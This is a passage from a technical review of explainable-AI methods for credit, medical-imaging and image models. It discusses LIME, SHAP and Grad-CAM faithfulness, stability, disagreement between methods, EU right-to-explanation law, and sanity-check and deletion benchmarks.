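Neither set of theorems covers LIME as people normally use it. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply because LIME is not complete, and they test LIME only in their experiments. Günther and colleagues describe LIME as a variant of the gradient and note that many of their negative results extend to anything that can be derived from the gradient alone. Standard LIME can't be derived that way, because it uses the model's outputs on altered inputs, some of them far from the original. Günther and colleagues do not give a proof for standard LIME, but a similar one would probably work, since a very deep tree could keep its outputs on those altered inputs and still predict anything on a random sample.

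Grad-CAM is further outside the scope of these results. Günther and colleagues consider only tabular data. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem requires completeness, which Grad-CAM generally lacks, and their image experiments did not include Grad-CAM.

The main limitation of these theorems for SHAP is that they concern classes of models, and a trained model may be much simpler than the most complicated member of its class. Every real decision tree has a finite depth. A developer can look it up and use the positive half of the theorem, but a rejected applicant usually can't, so for her the relevant class is every model the lender might have built. The experiments on trained networks suggest that the problem isn't confined to artificial models, at least for questions about small changes. Günther and colleagues report no comparable experiments, so it is less clear how often their result matters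 in practice.

Even an informative explanation may not be much use, because by this definition it only has to rule out some pattern of predictions, and the theorem doesn't identify which one. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. They add that uninformative explanations can still be useful heuristics for exploring data and debugging code, where an unjustified conclusion may do little damage.

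### Advice on changing a decision

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, no attribution method can provide both recourse and robustness. Recourse means telling people what to change to reverse a rejection, and robustness means giving similar people similar advice.

Their simplest example is the model $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose a user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change $x$ by at most 2. If $x$ is below −0.75, she has to decrease it, so the attribution must be negative. If $x$ is above 0.75, she has to increase it, so the attribution must be positive. In between, either direction works. An attribution that changes smoothly from negative to positive must be zero somewhere in that range, and a user at that point gets no advice even though either direction would work.

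Fokkema and colleagues also tested LIME and SHAP on a model that accepts a profile photograph if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected photograph, both methods gave every pixel almost the same score. Changing the pixels according to these scores would have made the whole picture lighter or darker without changing the contrast between the person and the background.

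The conflict between useful advice and smoothness disappears if the explanation can include several options, such as "darken the background or lighten the face". If a method can't provide both, Fokkema and colleagues argue that useful advice should take priority, because a user can accept her neighbour getting different advice but not advice that doesn't work.

### What the law asks for

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score, which suggested that her credit was very good. On 27 February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people in her position have a right to an explanation under the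 General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law.

According to the Court, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form, mainly so that she can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

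The judgment does not mention LIME or SHAP, but the words "actually applied" imply something close to faithfulness, not just plausibility. A SHAP chart also lacks the information that the Court suggested. A score of −12 for income compares the applicant with the background data. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that the score doesn't reveal whether a different income would have changed the result. The company could find that out by rerunning its model with a different income.

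Companies may have little incentive to choose the most revealing explanation. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider cases in which the company and the recipient have opposing interests. They argue that no post-hoc explanation is uniquely correct, so a company has enough freedom to produce one that nobody can contest. It doesn't need to attack the explanation method or falsify anything. For example, it could correctly calculate SHAP scores with several sets of background data and publish the ones it likes best.

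### Grounds for overturning a decision

Even an accurate explanation may not help someone prove that a decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine what an applicant could prove with LIME, anchors or counterfactuals. In one of their examples, LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would increase the chance of approval, and the applicant objects that this makes no sense. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if she is right and LIME's surrogate fits the model closely, the model must misestimate the probability of repayment for some input close to hers.

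That is too weak to overturn her rejection, because the error may concern a slightly different applicant and may not affect any decision. If the lender requires a 60% chance of repayment and the model estimates 45% when the true chance is 40%, the estimate is wrong but the rejection stands. Most models make errors somewhere, so finding one nearby is only a reason to look more closely at her case. Anchors and counterfactuals are slightly better because they can show that some nearby decision was wrong, but they can't show that hers was. Freiesleben and colleagues do not analyse ordinary SHAP scores, though they expect other explanation methods to have the same limitation.

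They propose three kinds of stronger evidence, one of which is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender trained 100 models the same way but with different random choices, and 70 reject the applicant while 30 approve her. Whichever decision is right given her data, at least 30% of the models get it wrong. If the lender has no reason to prefer the model it used, this disagreement is a serious argument against relying on that model alone.

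Another ground for challenging a rejection is an error in the data. If the lender's records show a debt that the applicant has already repaid, and the model approves her once someone corrects the entry, the lender can defend the rejection only by questioning its own model. To check this, she needs to see her data and run the model with the corrected values. The last ground is relevant evidence that the model has no field for, such as a signed contract for a new job. Because she can't test this evidence on the model, she has to persuade the lender.

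Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European law may already give people rights to all of this. The case is strongest for finding errors in the data, since the Court confirmed that people may check whether a company's data about them are correct. The Court also suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, which gives some support to letting applicants test the model. The judgment doesn't require a lender to train 100 models, which Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge could be a heavy burden. They also acknowledge that access to the model could expose business secrets, and they propose limiting the number of queries. Answering a few more queries would cost very little for a lender that already runs the model on every application.

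## Whether repeated runs and different methods agree

If a lender explained the same rejection twice, the two explanations could rank the applicant's features differently. The software might have drawn different random samples or run with different settings, or the lender might have retrained its model or switched to another explanation method. Some of these differences are errors, while others reflect a real change in the model or in what the explanation method measures.

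### Random samples

LIME switches features off at random, so each run fits its surrogate model to different data. *Green LIME* (2025) calls the resulting instability the most frequent criticism of the method. In *S-LIME* (2021), repeated runs on one prediction from a random forest of 500 trees gave different explanations.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, prove that for a linear model the random error in LIME's scores shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. Halving the error can therefore take four times as many samples. They also ran LIME 20 times, with 10,000 samples per run, on a model that used only two of ten features. Those two features had clearly non-zero scores, and the other eight stayed close to zero.

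Other models may need more or fewer samples. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) tried 1,000 to 7,000 samples on classifiers built from BERT and two similar language models. On film reviews, small changes in the number of samples led to very different explanations when that number was below about 4,000. *GLIME* (2023) proves that a certain number of samples is always enough, but the formula includes the factor $2^{4d}$, where $d$ is the number of features, and this factor exceeds a trillion for ten features. The test with 10,000 samples suggests that simple models need far fewer. *S-LIME* points out that it is hard to know how many samples are enough without repeating the run.

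Users also have a reason to keep the number of samples low, because running the model takes most of LIME's computing time, according to *BayLIME* (2020). Fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same scores every time, but this only hides the error. Using several seeds and comparing the rankings is more informative. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages the rank correlation over all pairs of runs, so a score of 1 means every run gave the same order. A high score doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, since a method that always ranked words by their position in the text would also score 1.

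Kernel SHAP also samples when there are too many feature sets to try them all. Huang and Marques-Silva tested the SHAP software on decision trees trained on six datasets, each with six to ten yes/no features. The trees were small enough to compute exact Shapley values for all 3,200 possible inputs. They drew SHAP's background data from the same uniform distribution that the exact calculation assumed, but SHAP's ranking of the features matched the exact ranking for only 3.53% of the inputs. For more than 70% of the inputs, SHAP put over four pairs of features in the wrong order (ten features make 45 pairs).

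This result is surprisingly poor for such small models. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets, which software can try in full, so much of the error may have come from the randomly drawn background data. Counting wrong pairs also treats a swap between two almost equal scores the same as a large mistake. That may be why the result looks so much worse than Bordt and von Luxburg's test, in which Kernel SHAP's scores lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

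### Settings

Even with unlimited samples, LIME's scores can depend on its settings. Garreau and von Luxburg show how this happens for a linear model. For tables, LIME treats a feature as "on" if the sampled value falls in the same quartile as the applicant's own value. Their formula for the score is equivalent to

$$\beta_j = a_j \times \bigl(\text{average of } x_j \text{ inside the quartile} - \text{average outside it}\bigr)$$

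where $a_j$ is the model's coefficient and samples close to the applicant count for more in both averages. If the model ignores a feature, $a_j$ is 0 and so is the score. The other scores are proportional to the model's coefficients, but the factor in brackets differs between features. In one example, the model was $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and the scores were 11.4 and −4.1, so a reader might think that $x_1$ mattered almost three times as much. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against relying on the size of the scores.

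The factor in brackets can also be zero. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the applicant's value is 0.5, in the quartile from 0 to 0.67. With a kernel width of about 0.7, the weighted samples are centred on the middle of the quartile. The averages inside and outside it are then equal, so LIME gives the feature a score of zero however large its coefficient is. For a coefficient of 10, the formula gives 1.3 at a width of 1 and −1.9 at a width of 0.4, so changing the width can reverse the sign of a score even though the model is linear.

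This failure depends on how the software measures distance. Garreau and von Luxburg used the feature values themselves, whereas LIME by default compares only which features are on or off. Every value inside the quartile then gets the same weight, so with enough samples the width no longer affects the scores of a linear model. Their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), analyses the default software and confirms that the scores are proportional to a linear model's coefficients. But it also finds that LIME produces misleading artefacts for models that divide the inputs into boxes, as decision trees do.

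SHAP scores depend on which applicants are in the background data and how many there are. Suppose an additive credit model gives points for income, with a standard deviation of 10 across applicants. If the background data is 100 randomly chosen applicants, their average income points will typically be off by about 1 point, and so will the SHAP score for income. That is enough to swap the ranks of two features with similar scores.

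### Retrained models

A ranking can also change because a developer retrains the model with a different random seed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can avoid this problem without a sacrifice. They consider three properties:

- Faithful: the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
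- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

Suppose a credit model uses two collinear (strongly correlated) features, income and debt-to-income ratio. Income scores higher after one training run, and the debt ratio scores higher after another. A complete ranking must put one first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it also puts income first for the second model, so it isn't faithful to that model. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

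The proof is short because it assumes that the scores can swap places. Correlation makes this likely but doesn't guarantee it, since one feature may be a much better predictor than the other. Boosted trees, which add trees one after another to correct the remaining error, are especially prone to such swaps. If the first tree splits on income, it captures much of the information that the debt ratio shares with income, so later trees gain less from splitting on the ratio. At a correlation of 0.9, a simplified theory predicts 5.3 times as many splits on the feature chosen first. In experiments, the figure was 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. Even so, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

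A proposed method called DASH trains many models with different seeds and averages each feature's absolute SHAP scores. Features that are equally important on average then come out roughly tied. On artificial data, two rankings from single models disagreed about the order of two correlated features 16–19% of the time. Averaging over 25 models reduced this to 3–4%. But for two closely related tumour measurements in a breast cancer dataset, the disagreement rate was still about 30% with 25 models and reached zero only with 50.

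The average describes what this kind of model tends to learn, which may be what a medical researcher wants to know. A rejected applicant needs to know about the one model the lender used, and an average over that model and 24 others doesn't give her that. Caraker and colleagues accept this limit, and for debugging a model in use they recommend showing its own SHAP scores with a warning about instability. They also say that their theorem is not a criticism of SHAP, which may describe each model correctly. If two models rely on different features, faithful explanations of them should differ.

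### Different methods on the same model

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, kept the model and the prediction fixed and changed only the explanation method. They first interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all of the data scientists thought that raw scores from different methods could not be compared, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

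Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into six measures. Suppose one method ranks four features in the order income, debt, age, postcode, and gives only debt a negative score. Another ranks them income, postcode, debt, age, and gives only postcode a negative score. The first four measures below use the top three features of each list.

| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
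| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same rank | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same rank and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two full orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.4 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all feature pairs in the same order | 2/3 |

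The study applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods to models trained on criminal-risk, credit, news and image data. It ran the sampling methods until the scores settled, or with far more samples than usual, so random error probably explains little of the disagreement between methods.

For a neural network trained on seven features of criminal defendants, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on news texts. When Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, signed rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is strict because a word ranked third by one method and fourth by another counts as a complete mismatch. But average rank correlation with the other methods was also low, at 0.27 for LIME and 0.11 for Kernel SHAP.

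On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Both methods scored regions taken from existing outlines of the objects in each picture, so they probably had few to rank. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The study did not include Grad-CAM.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half from industry and half from universities. When a pair included Kernel SHAP, participants chose it 67% of the time, compared with 7% for gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. In about a third of cases they cited the method's theory or how recent it was. In another third they said that the explanation matched their intuition, which makes it plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful to the model.

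Fourteen participants said they ran into such conflicts in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to resolve them. Krishna and colleagues combine these two groups to get their figure of 86%, or 12 of the 14 participants.

### Can conflicting explanations both be right?

One reply is that methods that measure different things should disagree. Han and colleagues' common framework supports this, and even on a linear model, methods can give different scores and all be correct. Take $3x_1 + 2x_2$ at the input (1,4), where the features average 0 and 4 in the background data. The plain gradient gives 3 and 2, which describe the effect of a small change in each feature. Gradient times input gives 3 and 8, which are the features' contributions compared with zero. SHAP gives 3 and 0, which are their contributions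 compared with the average.

Krishna and colleagues' results fit this reply quite well. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs did not agree well. Theory also predicts some agreement between methods that look very different. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that, for smooth image models, LIME's score for a region is close to the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores of its pixels.

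Disagreement between two methods doesn't by itself show that either is unfaithful, but it does show that users cannot treat them as interchangeable, as many practitioners seem to do. Differences in what the methods measure also can't explain why two runs of Kernel SHAP with the same background data give different scores. Both runs estimate the same quantity, so at least one must be wrong. A method can also estimate a clearly defined quantity badly, as LIME does when its surrogate fits poorly.

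Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness. LIME and Kernel SHAP both switch features off, so they can miss the same dependence. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree more about them, so a developer can increase agreement without improving the methods. Developers can also build models whose attributions hide what the models use.

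Two of the 14 practitioners who ran into conflicting explanations suggested choosing between them by measuring how faithful they are. But *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that there are many such measures, which leaves users unsure how to proceed.

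## Whether Grad-CAM heatmaps show what the network used

For some networks, simple algebra shows what Grad-CAM's heatmaps mean. For the rest, researchers have to rely on experiments, such as replacing a network's weights with random numbers to see whether the heatmap changes. Krishna and colleagues left Grad-CAM out of their comparison of methods, and the impossibility theorems do not cover it either.

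### Networks for which Grad-CAM is exact

Many image networks, including the standard versions of ResNet and DenseNet, end in the same way. They average each feature map of the last convolutional layer down to one number and combine these numbers in a single linear layer. If $w_k$ is the linear layer's weight for map $A^k$, the class score is

$$y = b + \sum_k w_k \cdot \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

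Every cell of map $k$ then has the same gradient, $w_k/Z$. Averaging equal numbers changes nothing, so this is also Grad-CAM's weight for the map. Before the ReLU, the heatmap's value at a cell is

$$L_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

which is exactly what that cell adds to the score. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, note that Grad-CAM gives the same result here as CAM, an older method designed for such networks.

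Even then, the heatmap is exact only for the cells of the last feature map. The network computes each cell from an area of the image that is usually much larger than the block of pixels under it, so a bright cell over the heart may reflect something further away. The software also rescales the heatmap to run from 0 to 1, so it can be just as bright when the network has very little evidence for a class as when it has a lot.

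### When gradients cancel

In other networks, the gradient can differ between cells of the same feature map. For example, if there is a single map with two cells and the score is $y = A_1 - A_2$, the gradients are +1 and −1. Their average is 0, so the heatmap is blank whatever the cells contain. But both cells affect the score. If their values are 3 and 1, the first adds 3 and the second subtracts 1, giving a score of 2.

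Averaging can also highlight the wrong cell. Suppose the score is $y = 3A_1 - A_2$ and the cells contain 1 and 2.

| | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient | 3 | −1 |
| Contribution to the score | 3 | −2 |
| Grad-CAM, with an average gradient of 1 | 1 | 2 |

Grad-CAM is brightest at the second cell, which lowers the score.

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the maps:

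$$L = \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example, HiResCAM gives 3 and −2, the true contributions. It gives the true contributions for any network in which a single linear layer follows the last convolutional layer, whether or not the network averages the maps first. If several fully connected layers follow, neither method is guaranteed to highlight only places the network used.

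Draelos and Carin calculated the average distance between the Grad-CAM heatmap and the cells' true contributions for each of 20 kinds of object in a standard collection of photographs. The distances ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, but they don't show how often the heatmap would mislead a viewer. They also come from versions of ResNet and DenseNet that Draelos and Carin built without the averaging step. In the standard versions, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heatmap, so the criticism applies only to some of the networks that people use.

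Where the error does apply, it can change which organs the heatmap highlights. Draelos and Carin show two examples from a network that detects abnormalities on CT scans. For lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, suggesting that the network had used those regions, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

They also asked crowd workers to compare 250 pairs of heatmaps from one of their modified networks. For most kinds of object, the workers judged Grad-CAM's heatmap to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%. Grad-CAM's heatmaps thus tended to look more convincing, although they were less accurate.

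Enlarging a coarse heatmap blurs it further. Suppose each cell covers a block 16 pixels wide, and one cell scores 1 while its neighbours score 0. Linear interpolation gives 0.5 at the border and reaches 0 only at the centre of the next block, so colour spreads 8 pixels into blocks that contributed nothing. HiResCAM has the same problem because its heatmaps start out just as coarse.

### Replacing the network's weights with random numbers

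If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

In the main test, the researchers replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random numbers in 17 steps, working back from the output towards the input. After each step, they recomputed the heatmaps and measured how similar they were to the originals. They repeated the test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

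In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained the smaller networks until they predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. The networks could do this only by memorizing the images, and on new images they did no better than guessing. If a method produces the same heatmap for one of these networks as for a network trained on the true labels, it can't be explaining how images relate to their labels.

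Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on it. In the main test, their heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no network. This weakens some of the original evidence for Grad-CAM, because the crowd workers in Selvaraju and colleagues' studies saw Guided Grad-CAM images. Much of the detail in those images may have come from edges in the photographs.

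Grad-CAM's own result was less clear on one measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness in two images. On Inception v3, the heatmaps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM changed least by this measure.

More recent tests mostly support the finding that Grad-CAM passes this check. *FedXCrop* (2026) randomized layers of a network that detects crop diseases and compared heatmaps for 40 apple images. When only the final classifier was randomized, the rank correlation between the new and original Grad-CAM heatmaps was 0.39. It fell to between 0.15 and 0.18 once the middle and early layers were randomized too. For SmoothGrad, the correlation was still 0.81 after the classifier and the last block of layers were randomized.

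But some methods closely related to Grad-CAM do badly. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) compared heatmaps for 60 medical images before and after the network lost its ability to classify anything. The correlation between the two sets was 1.00 for Eigen-CAM, 0.92 for LayerCAM and 0.68 for Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed more than any of these, so the fact that it passes doesn't mean that every method with a similar name does.

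A method must depend on the network's weights to be faithful, but that dependence doesn't guarantee that its heatmaps are right. In the example with the score $3A_1 - A_2$, new weights would usually change the Grad-CAM heatmap, so Grad-CAM would pass the test even though the original heatmap was brightest at the wrong cell. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator, and coloured the image with the output, would also pass easily.

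### Criticisms of the randomization test

A faithful method can also fail the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network may also respond most strongly to the digit, so the heatmaps for the trained and random networks could look alike and both be right.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the right heatmaps should differ. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the espresso, so a trained network had to ignore the baboon. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Guided backpropagation therefore passed this test, though it had failed Adebayo and colleagues' test. Yona and Greenfeld did not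 test Grad-CAM, and they agree that a method whose heatmaps do not depend on the model is useless for finding the model's faults. They worry that a carefully designed version of the test may be so easy to pass that it cannot separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. One problem is that it rewards noise. For two heatmaps $A$ and $B$, SSIM includes the factor

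$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both heatmaps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks behave somewhat like noise, so gradient methods may do well partly for this reason.

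The other problem is that randomizing a network from the top leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake in a photograph, the upper layers can't use that patch, whatever their weights are. A faithful heatmap should therefore leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. Similarly, randomizing only the final classifier changes the weight Grad-CAM gives each feature map but not the maps themselves, so the remaining correlation of 0.39 in *FedXCrop* is not necessarily a fault.

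Strongly activated parts of the feature maps also tend to stay important when the weights are random. Suppose a neuron with random weights combines two groups with the same number of activations, one group ten times as strong as the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group matches it is about 3% or less, according to a theorem by Binder and colleagues.

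In some networks, randomizing a layer hardly changes the output. ResNets, for example, contain skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so an explanation that changed completely would have been wrong.

Binder and colleagues also tested faithfulness by blurring the patches that each method scored highest and measuring the fall in the network's confidence. Guided backpropagation clearly beat several gradient methods that do better under randomization. However, blurring creates unnatural images, which weakens this test. They conclude that randomizing the network's weights can show whether a heatmap depends on those weights at all, but not which of two methods that pass is better.

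Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One of their versions reduces noise by averaging the heatmaps for 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing them. The other randomizes the whole network at once and calculates

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original heatmap, $\hat e$ is the heatmap after randomization, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a heatmap's values, which is higher the more evenly they are spread. A random network should produce a less orderly heatmap, so a higher result is better.

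All ten methods, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree, so they all pass if the test is a yes/no check. None was consistently the best, and in some settings Grad-CAM ranked slightly below heatmaps made of random numbers. Small differences in rank mean little, though, because Hedström and colleagues found that the original test and both revised versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74 for reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

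### Heatmaps and the location of disease

Medical researchers often check heatmaps against the places where doctors see disease. Saporta and colleagues did this for chest X-rays in 2022. Grad-CAM generally located abnormalities better than the six other methods they tested, but significantly worse than radiologists, especially when the abnormality was small or had a complicated shape. In 2021, Arun and colleagues found that all eight heatmap methods they tested located abnormalities on chest X-rays less accurately than networks trained to locate them.

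These are good reasons not to use a heatmap to find the edges of a tumour. But they don't show that the heatmaps misrepresented the networks, because a classifier may have used something other than the disease. There are four possibilities:

| | Network used the abnormality | Network used something else |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap on the abnormality | Faithful | Unfaithful, and hides the fault |
| Heatmap elsewhere | Unfaithful | Faithful, and reveals the fault |

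Both entries in the top row score well on a location test, and both in the bottom row score badly. A heatmap that correctly shows a network relying on a hospital's metal token therefore gets a low score. Draelos and Carin conclude that researchers should never judge an explanation's correctness by its overlap with the object.

Their own results show how such a test can favour the wrong method. They measured overlap as the area shared by the heatmap and the object's outline, divided by the total area the two cover. On their modified ResNet, Grad-CAM averaged 31.8% and HiResCAM 29.1%, although only HiResCAM matched the network's calculation exactly. Similarly, in *FedXCrop*, SmoothGrad's heatmaps pointed to diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM's but changed much less when the upper layers were random.

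Researchers still sometimes judge an explanation by whether it highlights the right place. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scores Grad-CAM and four other methods by how well they match outlines of collapsed lungs. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns against this inference in its title. Developers can train a network so that its heatmaps fall on the right area, but better overlap doesn't prove that the heatmaps show more faithfully what the network used.

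Asking doctors to rate heatmaps has the same limitation. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps. They found that 95% overlapped at least partly with the area where they expected the abnormality, and gave the heatmaps an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. Partial overlap is a lenient standard for such coarse heatmaps, and the review included only X-rays that the network had classified correctly. In 9% of the heatmaps, the clinicians also saw signs that the network was responding to artefacts in the image. Inspecting the heatmaps can't show whether the network used those artefacts or the heatmaps were wrong.

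To test whether the network used an artefact, the developers could remove it from the X-ray and run the network again, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers on their images. If the prediction changed by much more than it did after similar edits elsewhere in the image, the network was probably using the artefact.

Another option is to use a network for which the heatmap is exact, so that poor overlap reflects what the network used rather than an error in the heatmap. Draelos and Carin took HiResCAM's low overlap as a sign that their networks partly relied on backgrounds. They may be right, but overlap is also low when a network recognizes a dog by its face alone.

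### Equally accurate networks with different heatmaps

Even a faithful heatmap describes only one network, and another network may make equally good predictions for different reasons. Re Depaolini and Hasson studied this in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), using 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked. They took six networks already trained on other images, kept their weights fixed, and gave each a small trainable part to predict the average ratings. They trained ten versions of each model, varying the random seed and the data split.

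Two of the models, based on the DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins networks, predicted the human ratings almost equally well, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.62. Noise in the ratings limits even a perfect model to about 0.82. Grad-CAM heatmaps from different versions of the same type of network were similar, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 across the six types. Agreement between different types was generally weak to moderate and varied a lot from image to image.

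The high agreement within each type is less impressive because all ten versions shared the same fixed feature maps, so only the weights given to those maps could differ. Re Depaolini and Hasson also removed feature maps that did not help predict the ratings of the images they were explaining, which may have affected the agreement.

Like Grad-CAM's heatmaps, LIME's agreed poorly across networks, although its surrogates fitted the models only moderately well. When the researchers covered small patches of each image and measured the change in the prediction, the resulting maps were almost uncorrelated for most pairs of networks. The exception was VGG16 and VGG19, two closely related networks whose maps had a correlation of 0.35.

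Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between the models. People's ratings of authenticity correlated strongly with their ratings of image quality. After the researchers controlled for quality, the VGG models' predictions barely correlated with authenticity, while those of the other four models still correlated weakly.

The study is therefore not evidence that Grad-CAM misrepresents any of these networks. It does undermine an inference researchers often make, that people use the same parts of an image as a network does. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that heatmaps from a successful model are only weak evidence about how people judge images. The same caution applies to a radiologist who sees a heatmap from one of two equally accurate networks, since the other network might have highlighted a different part of the lung.

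## Tests on models whose true reasons are known

Nobody has a list of a real model's reasons to check an explanation against, so researchers test explanations in two other ways. Some remove the features that an explanation scores highest and measure how much the output changes. Others run a ground-truth test, in which they alter the training data so that they know what the model relies on.

### Deletion and insertion

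In a deletion test, software removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring one, and records the model's output after each step. If the explanation is faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and adds the features back in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. For example, the model $5x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3$ outputs 9 at (1,1,1), and removing a feature means setting it to 0.

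| Order of features | Outputs during deletion | Average | Outputs during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 4, 1, 0 | 1.67 | 5, 8, 9 | 7.33 |
| $x_3, x_2, x_1$ | 8, 5, 0 | 4.33 | 1, 4, 9 | 4.67 |

The correct order gives the lower average for deletion and the higher average for insertion. Papers usually report these averages as the area under each curve.

With images, removing a pixel usually means painting it black, grey or the average colour. A network has not been trained on photographs full of grey holes, so its output may fall because the picture is strange and not because the missing pixels mattered. To measure how large this effect can be, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard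 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the pictures, and most of the original fall came from their strangeness. The patch-covering test in the Grad-CAM paper is open to the same objection.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues call their solution ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy means the explanation method was better at finding informative pixels. On three collections of photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random, and often worse. Two methods that combine the squares or the variance of many noisy gradients did much better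 than random.

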